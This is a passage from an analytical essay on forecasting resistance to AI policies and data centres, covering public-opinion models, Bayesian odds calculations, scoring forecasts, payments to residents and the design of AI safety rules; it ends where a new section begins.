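Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist, proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat. When government does more of something, fewer people ask for more of it, and when government does less, more people do. In symbols:

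D = I − A

Public demand for more of a policy (D) is the level people would ideally like (I) minus the actual level (A), so a negative D means they want less. Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* tested this model on American spending on defence and five social programmes, and found that demand for more spending fell when appropriations rose. The model works only if people have a reasonable idea of what the government is doing.

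The model is consistent with what happened in Stockholm. It describes whether people want more or less of a policy, while status quo bias affects whether they would keep or abolish the one they have. A driver could want to keep a €2 charge and still object to raising it to €4.

Suppose the average person wants AI rules to have a strictness of 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the actual level is 20. Demand for stricter rules is then 40. A major law that raises the actual level to 40 should cut demand to 20, if people hear about it. But if more capable AI meanwhile raises the level people want to 80, demand stays at 40, and the law will seem to have changed nothing. Loosening the rules should increase demand.

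So far, demand for AI regulation has stayed high and roughly level. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who said there was "too little" was 65% in early 2026 and 68% in the summer, not a significant change. Other polls don't extend this trend because their questions were different. In September 2024, 72% told YouGov that they wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). In a June 2026 poll, 53% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 37% of Republicans thought there was too little, according to Columbia Gorge News.

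The model predicts level demand when Congress has passed no general AI law and few people have noticed the state laws. But demand would also stay level if people said "too little" out of general unease, whatever the government did. A better test would be to ask the same question before and after the RAISE Act's duties take effect, both in New York and in a similar state without such a law.

If the model holds for AI, the first visible rule carries less risk of public backlash than the fifth or sixth. But average opinion can hide a minority who already think the rules go too far, as happened with Britain's age checks.

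### Four questions about the path after the start

A forecaster can ask four questions about a particular deployment or rule, where each "yes" makes fading more likely:

1. Will people see within a year that the harm they feared has not happened?
2. Will those who bear the cost also get a benefit that they notice?
3. Will the cost stay about the same, with little risk of an accident or a further increase?
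4. Will the arrangement run for at least six months before opponents get a realistic chance to reverse it?

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faded |
| Smoking bans | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly faded |
| New York's charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Faded somewhat |
| San Francisco's robotaxis | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | Faded |
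| French fuel tax | No | No | No | Yes | Grew |
| US data centres | Unclear | Rarely | No | No | Grew, mostly before opening |

With three or four "yes" answers, a forecaster can reasonably expect opposition to be five to ten points lower a year after the start than just before it. This is well below the change in Stockholm, because such a well-known case probably overstates how far opinion usually moves. With one "yes" or none, the forecaster should expect opposition to grow, and with two, the forecaster should leave the poll figure unadjusted. The test is based on only six cases, counting the smoking bans as one. The questions come from those same cases, so their good fit in the table is not evidence that they will work on a new one.

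## Combining the evidence into a probability

Forecasters usually combine evidence such as a poll and news of a petition into a single probability by starting from the base rate and adjusting it for each piece of evidence. The size of each adjustment depends on how much more common that evidence is in cases that end in backlash than in cases that don't. Nobody has measured most of these adjustments for AI projects, so the two worked forecasts here use assumed values and label them as assumptions.

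### A contested data centre

Suppose residents have organised a petition against a data centre in their town, and the elected council will vote on the project in four months. The question is whether the developer or a public body will cancel the project within a year.

The forecaster needs a rule for what counts as a cancellation. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) covers 46 US projects that ran into trouble because of local opposition. In 20 of them the developer withdrew before a formal vote, and 14 had only stalled. Google could reapply three months after withdrawing from Franklin Township, Indiana, but would have had to wait a year after a denial. In this example, a withdrawal counts as a cancellation if the developer has not reapplied by the end of the year, and a stalled project counts as surviving.

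The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. About 25 of every 100 contested projects were cancelled in the 2025 count, so the starting odds are 1 to 3. A likelihood ratio is the share of cancelled projects that showed a sign, divided by the share of surviving projects that showed it. Each sign multiplies the odds by its ratio:

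New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Probability = odds / (1 + odds)

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.33 | 25% |
| Elected officials will vote on the project | 2 (assumption) | 0.67 | 40% |
| Residents have organised a petition | 1.5 (assumption) | 1.00 | 50% |

The likelihood ratios have to be assumed because Gutierrez's list contains no projects that went ahead. The list could show how often cancelled projects had faced a petition, but calculating a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often projects that went ahead had faced one.

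### Signs that overlap

The 50% estimate is too high if the two signs tend to occur together. An approaching vote gives residents a deadline and an audience, so petitions should be more common where a vote is due. The next table covers 1,000 hypothetical contested projects, and all its counts are assumptions.

| Sign | 250 cancelled projects | 750 surviving projects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote due | 150 (60%) | 225 (30%) | 2 |
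| Petition | 120 (48%) | 240 (32%) | 1.5 |
| Petition, where a vote is due | 78 of 150 (52%) | 90 of 225 (40%) | 1.3 |

Once the forecaster knows about the vote, the petition multiplies the odds of cancellation by 1.3. The odds become 0.33 × 2 × 1.3, or 0.87, which is a probability of 46%. Counting the imaginary projects gives the same answer, since 168 have both signs and 78 of those are cancelled.

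A four-point error hardly matters, but the error grows quickly with more signs. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a researcher with 12 pieces of evidence about why a democracy collapsed, nine of which favour one explanation. If ordinary evidence has a ratio of 5 and a secret memo 50, the combined ratio is 156,250, which is near certainty. A sceptic who uses ratios of 1.5 and 2 instead gets about 15 from the same evidence.

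López and colleagues propose a calculation that uses only the nine-to-three count and gives a factor of about 21. That factor falls to about 14 if the pieces of evidence have a correlation of just 0.02, and to about 2 if the correlation is 0.30. A forecaster with ten signs from one group of angry neighbours should therefore use at most two or three of them.

### Scoring the forecast

The table gives the Brier scores for both outcomes.

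| Forecast | Score if the project is cancelled | Score if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate alone, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Overlap ignored, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overlap corrected, 46% | 0.29 | 0.21 |

If the project survives, the forecaster's 46% will score worse than the 25% base rate, but that wouldn't show that the extra work was a mistake. On average, 46% scores better whenever the true chance of cancellation is above about 36%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. We can't tell from one project whether the true chance was above that.

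### Identity checks for chatbot users

A rule can be popular, resisted and durable at the same time, so the second example needs several forecasts.

American states are already moving towards such checks. California's new law requires chatbot operators to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators there must provide several methods of checking age, at least one of which works without government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Operators can avoid the checks by removing the restricted features, but adults who want those features may have to prove their age (Popular AI, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, 2026).

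Suppose a state with ten million adults requires every chatbot user to show an identity document starting in July 2027. Britain's age checks for websites are the closest precedent.

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the first independent statewide poll after the start find more than 50% in favour? | 84% |
| Will at least 100,000 adults in the state sign a petition against the rule within 90 days? | 33% |
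| Will a large VPN provider's figures show sign-ups in the state at least doubling in the first week? | 90% |
| Will the legislature repeal the rule within two years? | 5% |

The forecast for majority support starts from the roughly 70% who backed the British checks. It assumes a ten-point drop, to 60%, because far more people will admit to using a chatbot than to visiting a pornography site, and they may resent showing a document for it. Assuming the actual figure typically differs from 60% by about ten points (one standard deviation), the chance that it stays above 50% is 84%.

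The petition threshold is 1% of adults, about the share who signed in Britain. One success in one case doesn't justify a probability of 100%, so a standard correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure. That gives two successes in three cases, or odds of 2 to 1. The forecast then multiplies the odds by an assumed 0.5 because the British case is known partly for its huge petition, and by another assumed 0.5 because the state has no official petition site that can lead to a debate. The odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%.

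The 90% for evasion is an assumption, based on the fourteenfold rise that one VPN provider reported in Britain. People can evade a state law without organising, and a VPN easily makes them appear to be in another state. The question is flawed because providers like to publish surges and may not report a quiet week, so the forecaster should get a provider to agree in advance to share its figures. The probability should be lower for New York's actual law, since many users could do without the restricted features.

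The forecast for repeal starts from the estimate of under 5% for a typical AI rule. There is little reason to go higher if the rule has majority support and its opponents are weakly organised. A court could still suspend the checks if a company sued, however popular they were, so suspension needs a separate forecasting question.

If the answers were independent, the chance that the rule would have majority support, provoke the petition and still survive would be 0.84 × 0.33 × 0.95, or 26%. The chance that it would have majority support, be widely evaded and still survive would be 72%. The answers aren't quite independent, since an unpopular rule is more likely to attract signatures and be repealed. A single forecast of "backlash" would be ambiguous, because the right number would be 33% if the reader took it to mean the petition and 5% if they took it to mean repeal.

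### When sources disagree

Before averaging two sources, a forecaster should check that they measure the same thing, because otherwise the average has no clear meaning. Heatmap put the investment cancelled in the third quarter of 2026 at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. When Relae was still called Carbon Direct, it counted only projects of at least 100 megawatts or ones that the developer explicitly described as serving AI, according to Gutierrez. Data Center Watch also reports about $130 billion, but for the first quarter and for projects that were "blocked or delayed".

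Sources that agree may not be independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. McLaren's article summarises a trade publication's report of Relae's figures, and Johnson's covers the same figures, so they count as one source. Gutierrez gives the same annual totals as Heatmap but cites Heatmap for them, so they don't confirm Heatmap's count.

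There is a formula for partial overlap. If k sources are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent sources, according to Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With an assumed correlation of 0.7, three trackers that read the same local newspapers are worth 3 / 2.4, or 1.25 independent trackers.

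Forecasters can also discount related reports too much. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source only once. When the reports within each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded useful evidence. When a source's reports always matched, the instruction was correct, and Claude Haiku 5.5's answers improved. Anyone who asks a model to combine reports should therefore tell it how the reports are related.

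Once the sources are comparable and reasonably separate, an equal-weight average is hard to beat. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research and found that simple averages often did better than weighted ones that should have been better in theory. One reason is that estimating the weights introduces errors of its own. Averaging helps much less when the forecasts rely on the same information, and a very inaccurate forecast can make the average worse. Some studies favour the median because one extreme forecast can't move it far.

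Suppose the odds calculation gives 46% for the data centre, a panel of local people gives 60% and a language model gives 35%. The average is 47%. Giving the panel double weight raises it only to 50%, so the weights aren't worth debating at length.

An average of forecasts can be too cautious when the sources know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of two experts forecasting whether a coin of unknown bias will land heads. Each has seen one flip land heads, and each says two-thirds. That is right if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, the evidence is two heads and the probability should be three-quarters. Forecasters often correct for this by moving the average towards 0 or 1. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) explains this adjustment by the fact that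 people hold different information. The adjustment may be justified when averaging forecasts from a planning lawyer and a church organiser, but not from two consultants who read the same tracker.

### Giving a range and updating it

The simplest way to get a range is to change one input at a time and recalculate.

| Input | Values tried | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 25% to 50% | 46% to 72% |
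| Ratio for a vote by elected officials | 1.5 to 3 | 39% to 57% |
| Extra ratio for the petition | 1 to 1.5 | 40% to 50% |

The choice of base rate affects the forecast most. The 50% is Heatmap's estimate for projects that met local backlash in 2026, and it is more recent than the 25%. But a project may be in that group because it had a petition, and the calculation would then count the petition twice. Giving the two base rates equal weight produces a forecast of 59%, with a plausible range of about 40% to 70%. For a real project in December 2026, 59% is more defensible than 46%. The forecaster should record 59% for scoring, because the Brier score is calculated from a single probability.

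A forecast with a deadline should also change as time passes, even if nothing happens. If the 46% chance of cancellation were spread evenly over the year, a project that survived the first six months would have a 30% chance of being cancelled in the next six (0.23 / 0.77). But the risk is concentrated around the council's vote, so the forecast should change little before the vote and sharply after it.

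If the council approves the project, the forecast should fall, but not to zero. If approvals are 0.3 times as common among projects that later fail as among those that survive, the odds of failure drop from 0.87 to 0.26, and the probability to 21%. The aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, approved a rezoning 6–0 in April 2024, then unanimously removed data centres from the town's zoning code six months later. In Warrenton, Virginia, the council approved an Amazon data centre in February 2023. Voters removed all four members who had approved it, but not until November 2024, too late to count in a one-year forecast.

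It helps to list in advance the events that will trigger an update, such as a filed petition, a lawsuit, a new poll of the town or a change in who has the authority to decide. Another newspaper article about a petition the forecaster already knows about should not change the probability.

### Common errors

| Error | How to notice it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Treating support as consent | The forecast cites the share in favour but nothing about what the rule would make people do | Forecast petitions, evasion and repeal separately |
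| Counting one signal twice | Two reasons for the forecast trace back to the same event or dataset | Ask how common the later sign is once the earlier one is known |
| Moving from national to local figures | The forecast would read the same with another town's name in it | Poll the town, or widen the range |
| Ignoring venues | Nobody can name the body that could stop the project, or its next meeting | Check the law before the polls |

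National figures can hide large local differences. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) used language models to simulate opinion in several counties. In the simulations, supporters outnumbered opponents by 41 points in Taylor County, Texas, while opponents led by five points in Loudoun County, Virginia. In a national poll of real people, supporters led by about two points. The simulated county figures may be badly wrong, but they illustrate how much local opinion can differ from the national figure.

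New venues can also become relevant after a forecast is made. In summer 2026 the governor of Texas paused about 1,800 data centres, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. A forecast based on counting town councils would have missed this.

### Keeping a record

The record for each forecast should contain the exact question, the source that will settle it, the date, the probability and the base rate at the time. It should also list the assumed ratios, so that the forecaster can later see which ones were wrong. The forecaster should keep the old entry after updating a forecast.

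Forecasters can improve their average Brier score by skipping hard questions, so they should fix the list of questions in advance, for example by covering every site on a company's shortlist. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that someone with an average of 0.16 does best to skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. That would rule out the data centre forecast, which is the kind a developer most needs. Where people choose their own questions, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) compares each person's score with others' scores on the same question.

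With a few dozen results, a forecaster can split the average score into parts, using a formula that MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?*:

Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + reliability

Here f is the share of events that happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. Reliability measures poor calibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. In the earlier example of ten petition drives, the forecaster who said 95% or 5% scores 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.0225, or about 0.18. Overconfidence adds only the last 0.0225, and it is easier to fix than an inability to tell the towns apart.

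### How many forecasts show skill

A forecaster's score over a small number of questions depends mostly on luck. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten percentage points off still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won a football forecasting tournament of 64 matches by 0.002, but concluded that the win was probably luck because a convincing margin would have been about 0.02.

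The same reasoning gives the number of resolved forecasts, N, needed to show that a forecaster beats the base rate. Let δ be the typical difference between their forecasts and the base rate. If their probabilities are exactly right, their expected gain in average score over the base rate is about δ². The standard deviation of this gain is at most δ/√N. For the expected gain to be twice that maximum, N must be 4/δ².

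If the forecasts typically differ from the base rate by 20 points, as 46% does from 25%, N is 4/0.04, or 100. With that many forecasts, a perfect forecaster still has only about an even chance of showing a lead of two standard deviations, because the actual lead falls below its expected value half the time. Raising that chance to 84% requires 9/δ² forecasts.

| Typical difference from the base rate | Forecasts for an even chance of showing skill | Forecasts for an 84% chance |
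|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 900 |
| 20 points | 100 | 225 |
| 30 points | 45 | 100 |

These numbers hold only if the outcomes are independent, and local disputes often are not. A jump in electricity prices could turn dozens of councils against data centres in the same month. By Shao and colleagues' formula, 100 forecasts whose errors have a correlation of only 0.05 provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. A developer with ten contested projects a year is therefore unlikely to learn from its own record whether its forecaster is any good. Several developers could pool their records, preferably from different states and years, since a hundred forecasts about Ohio in November 2026 would mostly test whether the forecaster had noticed the national mood.

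## Designing safety policy with resistance in mind

A policymaker facing a forecast of resistance can change the policy, change how the government introduces it, go ahead anyway or drop it. Suppose a state wants to require every chatbot user to show an identity document. The rule would be worth 100 points if it lasts, and a failed attempt would lose 20 points because legislators would be wary of trying again. The values and probabilities in the table are invented.

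| Choice | Value if it lasts | Chance that it lasts | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead as drafted | 100 | 60% | 52 |
| Let users prove their age without a document | 80 | 90% | 70 |
| Run a six-month trial first | 95 | 75% | 66 |
| Check only users who volunteer | 40 | 95% | 37 |
| Drop the rule | 0 | – | 0 |

The voluntary version is the least likely to fail, but it is worth less than the original draft because most children would decline the check. A concession is worth making if it removes what people object to and keeps what makes the rule work. The forecast provides only the third column, so somebody also has to estimate how much each concession would reduce safety.

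### Who bears the visible cost

Rules that visibly cost ordinary people money tend to be unpopular. In a study of why Swiss voters reject energy taxes and similar incentives, Stadelmann-Steffen and Dermont cite earlier research that found perceived cost was one of the main reasons. A government can often put the cost on companies instead. Requiring companies to test AI models does not noticeably raise users' bills, while an identity check takes time and privacy from every user.

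When a policy moves the cost to developers, the resistance comes from them instead. Developers are few, well funded and used to lobbying, so the policymaker avoids a small risk of mass protest but takes on a large risk that legislators will cut clauses in committee.

The visible cost of data centres is usually the electricity bill. Heatmap found that areas with rising bills were more likely to restrict data centres, and reported in January 2026 that Microsoft had pledged to pay more for its power. Such pledges probably raise support less than polls suggest. In the Harvard and MIT poll, people who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. According to the Salata Institute, the estimated effect fell by about half after the researchers accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs and community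 life.

### Payments

In June 2026 the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate, paid to all residents, would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Paying everyone in a median-sized county $10,000 would cost about $240 million, only 2.4% of a $10 billion project like the one proposed in Van Wert, Ohio.

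A $10,000 payment could in theory win majority support for a data centre. About 18% of the sample already supported one, and another 41% named $10,000 or less as the payment they would need, for a total of 59%. But about 18% of all adults wanted more than $1 million. In a town of 8,000 voters, that is more than 1,400 people, and a petition there might need only 800 signatures.

The best-known evidence against payments comes from Switzerland, where in 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed about 300 people in a village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste store. Just over half said they would accept it. When the interviewers added an offer of several thousand dollars a year for each resident, acceptance fell to about a quarter, and raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind. Many people apparently saw hosting the waste as a civic duty and the money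 as a bribe.

Later studies disagree about how general this is. In *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, Simora, Frondel and Vance found that payment lowered acceptance in Germany, either because it displaced public spirit or because it suggested that the lines were harmful. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in a randomised experiment on nuclear waste that economic incentives could increase acceptance. The UK government's *Community benefits and shared ownership for low carbon energy infrastructure* cites three large surveys in which people were more willing to accept energy projects near their homes if the community would benefit.

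In *Wind energy acceptability across five major economies*, Lindvall, Elwing and colleagues (2025) asked 8,654 people about new wind turbines in their region, then asked again with part of the revenue going to people who lived nearby. Support fell from 65% to 61%. Strong opponents became a little less negative, and strong supporters became less positive. Some of this would happen with any second question, since people at either end of a scale can only move towards the middle. In the United States, opposition was 25% both times. Most respondents presumably did not live near a planned turbine, so they would not have received any of the money.

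These results suggest that crowding out is a smaller danger for data centres than for Swiss nuclear waste. Payment can displace a sense of duty only where people have one, and few Americans feel a duty to host a data centre. *Can't buy me acceptance?* (2022), a German wind study, may be more relevant because data centres have many opponents. It found that payments pleased supporters and people with weak preferences but did not win over the small group of opponents.

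NorthPoint Development, which wanted to build a data centre in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, offered $10,000 to each of about 4,500 households. The median household income there is about $60,000. Many residents called the offer a bribe or said it would not cover the fall in the value of their homes, according to TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026). One man who lived beside the site accused the developer of trying to divide directly affected residents like him from people a couple of miles away. The township had already rejected the project on zoning grounds, and in September 2026 the developer was still fighting that decision in court.

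The offer equals the survey's median of $10,000, but it was for each household, whereas the survey described a rebate for every resident, so a family of four would get a quarter as much per person. Residents would also have to wait for the money until the first building could open, according to Times Leader's *The proposal includes $10,000 grants to every eligible household*. In De Soto, Kansas, another developer offered each household $1,000 a year in tax and utility credits for ten years (CBS News' *Data center developer offers residents of Kansas town $1,000 each* (2026)). At an interest rate of 5%, those credits are worth about $7,700 today.

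Money may persuade officials more easily than residents. *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (Bolus, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the council of Olyphant, Pennsylvania, voted five to two to accept a $101 million benefits agreement, although residents pleaded with it not to. The agreement left out the local school district. A forecaster should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that a council will reject a project after such an offer, but not their estimate of the chance of a referendum or a recall.

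Breakey et al. (2025) argue that a payment can be a bribe even when the company means well, if it improperly influences how people decide. Companies can reduce that problem by compensating people for specific harms, such as noise or lost property value, and paying the most to those who live closest. They can also reduce it by letting the community control the money, which the UK review found was associated with a better reception.

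### Phasing in, trials and early involvement

Phasing in a rule can reduce backlash if each step affects new people or comes after those affected have had time to prepare. It can also create a new grievance every year, as France's fuel tax did. A safer way to phase in a rule for AI developers is to start with the few largest companies and extend it to others later, because extending it doesn't raise costs for companies already covered.

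Stockholm's voters approved the congestion charge after a trial that cut traffic by about a fifth. Holding a trial before a vote also suits robotaxis or age checks, where most of the benefits and drawbacks appear within months. It works poorly for rules against rare disasters. If a six-month trial of mandatory model testing passed without a catastrophe, companies could tell voters about every delay, but nobody could tell whether the tests had prevented a catastrophe.

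Residents who learn about a project late often object to the secrecy as well as the project. Some people in Hazle suspected that officials and the developer were hiding details. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor banned non-disclosure agreements between local governments and data centre developers. Lindvall and colleagues cite research in which the effect of payments depended on how fair and inclusive people thought the decision was. Most of this evidence comes from comparing projects or attitudes, so it doesn't prove that earlier meetings would have prevented a dispute.

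Early involvement also gives opponents more time to organise. It is still worth doing if residents can change something that matters to them, such as the size of the site or its source of power. If they can change only minor details, a consultation will probably make them angrier.

### Clear explanation

Explanation helps when people think a policy will cost them more than it will. In *Cost Perceptions and the Support for Carbon Pricing*, Behringer, Endres and Korsinnek (2025) gave randomly chosen Germans an estimate of what carbon pricing cost them personally. Participants tended to overestimate the current cost, and their support rose when they learned the true figure. They underestimated what a higher future price would cost them, and learning the true figure reduced their support.

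A government should find out what people believe before it predicts how they will react to a leaflet. An accurate leaflet about identity checks could reassure people who think the state will keep their documents but alarm people who had not realised that the rule covered adults.

The Rainey Center, which tested arguments for data centres on voters, reports much larger effects. After voters heard about community benefits, the share who became more supportive exceeded the share who became less supportive by 28 percentage points. For a pledge to protect electricity customers, the gap was 22 points. These figures count any movement, however slight, so total support did not necessarily rise by that much. The voters also heard no reply from opponents.

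### Reporting and testing duties for AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most powerful AI models that require some mixture of transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The public has little reason to resist these requirements, because they place no visible burden on users and most Americans already think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

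Developers have resisted AI rules in legislatures and governors' offices. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how California's SB 53 of 2025 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. Governors or legislators also stopped, weakened or delayed SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's AI act under industry pressure, which makes four out of four well-known state bills. Adding one imaginary bill that was stopped, weakened or delayed and one that passed intact gives a rate of 83%. Bills that pass intact attract less attention, so about 70% is a more sensible forecast of the chance that industry pressure will stop, weaken or delay the next such bill.

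Testing by outsiders will probably meet more resistance than self-reporting. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that California has a voluntary scheme for auditors and will have a register of them from 2029, but that neither law requires developers to accept an audit. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification. The federal Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, and it could challenge any binding requirement in court.

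National AI rules attract different opponents when they include pre-emption, which overrides state laws. A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). States and advocacy groups defeated pre-emption twice in 2025. Safety advocates may also oppose such a bill. Roll Call reported that one group objected to the House draft of June 2026 because it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A legislator who wants the safety provisions to survive should forecast their chances with and without the pre-emption clause.

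### Incident disclosure

SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The exemption is an example of designing a rule to reduce resistance. Companies worry more about lawsuits and bad press than about the work of filing a report, so they have less reason to oppose confidential reporting than public reporting.

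This concession prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acts on what it learns. A compromise would keep reports confidential for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then publish everything except details that would help an attacker. Companies would probably fight publication in the legislature, with perhaps an even chance of weakening it.

The public is very unlikely to resist incident disclosure itself. But disclosure could increase resistance to AI deployments, because each report gives people a specific event and a company to blame. Keeping incidents quiet to avoid that resistance can also be risky for a developer. Cruise lost its robotaxi permits partly because it did not give regulators the full facts about a crash.

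### Identity and age checks

Age checks differ from the other measures because they burden ordinary users. In the earlier forecast for a state rule requiring identity documents, widespread evasion was much more likely than a large petition, and repeal was unlikely. Few users who object can stop the rule themselves, but companies can sue. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. Much of the speech on chatbots is lawful for children, so courts might treat age checks on chatbots differently.

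The most useful step is to reduce the personal information each user must hand over. New York's law does this by requiring an alternative to government identification, which addresses the main objection people raised in Britain. This doesn't prevent evasion, and a legislature that restricted VPNs in response would impose a loss on a much larger group of people.

### A pause or compute limit

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, 64% of US adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The question included no drawbacks, and support would probably fall if it included lost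 investment or slower medical research.

A pause on training new models might provoke little public resistance, because people would keep the chatbots they have. A limit on the total computing power that companies may use could provoke more, because it might make existing services slower or more expensive, so the two policies need separate forecasts.

Developers, investors and much of the federal government would strongly resist either design. They could lobby the legislature and governor, sue, ask Congress to pre-empt state law, or move training to another state or country. Moses reports that AI companies tend to oppose giving the government power to shut down their models, but still expects California to pass some version of a shutdown law. A binding moratorium is much less likely, and a reasonable starting forecast is a 10% chance that California enacts one by the end of 2027. The governor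 who vetoed SB 1047 leaves office in January, so past vetoes are weaker evidence of what the state will do.

The forecasts below are judgements, and "weakened" includes delays and narrower duties.

| Measure | Main opponents | Large public campaign against it | Opponents get it stopped or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing duties | Developers, federal officials | Under 5% | About 70% |
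| Public incident disclosure | Developers | Under 5% | About 50% |
| Identity checks for chatbots | Users, some companies | About 33% | About 25%, mostly through courts |
| Pause or compute limit | Developers, investors, federal officials | About 10% | Over 90% |

Public opinion is a poor guide to the last column. People in most of the countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed prefer safety to innovation, but the measure that places the greatest demands on developers is the least likely to survive intact.

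### Managing resistance or obeying it

Some advocates of democracy would object to planning around public resistance at all. People who live beside a data centre know things about noise, water and traffic that its developer does not, and they will bear the consequences if the developer is wrong. On this view, their resistance is a decision about their own community, and an official who treats it as a risk to manage has already decided that the project should go ahead.

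Companies can also use forecasts to avoid having to win residents' consent. In the University of Virginia survey, the median price of support was $10,000 among people with household incomes below $75,000 and $50,000 among those with incomes above $150,000. A company seeking the cheapest agreement would look for poor towns, especially in states where residents cannot force a vote.

One reason to manage resistance rather than yield to it is that the people who resist a policy do not always represent the public. About 1% of British adults signed the petition against age checks, while about 70% supported the checks. If ministers had obeyed the petition, a small, motivated group would have overruled the majority. Many of the people a safety rule protects, including children and people in other countries, also cannot vote where the rule is made. Opinion before a policy starts can be a poor guide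 to what people will want a year later, as it was in Stockholm.

Both arguments are right about some cases, depending mainly on what the forecaster changes. Burying a power line or dropping a document requirement addresses an objection. Declaring an emergency to prevent a referendum, as the village of Ashville tried to do, leaves the objection unaddressed and takes away people's means of acting on it. A practical test is whether the official would be willing to publish the forecast together with the response. An official who moved the fans because they expected anger about noise would pass easily, while one who held a vote before Christmas because they expected a petition would not.

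A binding vote deserves more weight than a forecast or a protest, because everyone could take part. Officials can reasonably proceed despite a loud minority's objections, but they need a much better reason to try to bypass a majority vote.

### Public anger as friction

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI welcome public anger because it slows companies down. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay addressed to the AI safety community, makes the best case for this view. It argues that public hostility helps whistleblowers and journalists act, pushes companies to make promises that others can hold them to, and leads companies to expect regulation. Even failed bills have some effect, because a company that expects another may spend more on safety. Public opinion is also better at stopping things than starting them, which favours caution.

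Policymakers may be able to turn anger about data centres into support for safety rules. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a data centre built with AI guardrails and one built without rules, 74% chose the guardrails and 6% chose no rules. A state could act on this preference by requiring the operators of very large data centres to accept independent audits of the models they train there. Towns lack the staff and, in most cases, the legal power to require such audits.

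The case against local bans is that they concern land, water and electricity, and leave the dangerous uses of AI untouched. Exponent found companies that had withdrawn a project and applied again nearby. Others may build abroad, where the think tank ITIF says data centres have substantially more support. ITIF argues that blocking them would reduce investment in the United States and weaken its security. If ITIF is right about where the projects would go, bans could move training to places with weaker safety laws without reducing how much training takes place.

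The direct delay is also likely to be small. If AI computing capacity doubles every year and local opposition permanently removes 3% of it, roughly the share of planned projects cancelled in 2025, capacity would reach any given level about 16 days later than otherwise. Removing 10% would delay it by about 55 days. These figures may be too high, because some of the cancelled capacity would reappear elsewhere, and Clark and Halsey consider grid connections a greater obstacle than local opposition.

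The essay concedes that anger can backfire through badly designed laws or companies that only pretend to be safer. A commenter warns that poorly informed hostility also drives some people to the other side, and that popular criticism often treats advanced AI as marketing hype. Someone who thinks powerful AI is fictional has no reason to want it tested for dangerous abilities.

Construction delays alone are therefore a weak argument for encouraging opposition to data centres. The opposition could have much larger political effects, but the evidence for them is mostly historical analogy. California's governor and legislators moved towards stricter AI rules in the autumn of 2026, while public anger was rising, but nobody has shown that one caused the other. A safety advocate would do better to work on rules that explicitly address the danger than to hope a zoning dispute will lead to them.

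### Forecasts that change the outcome

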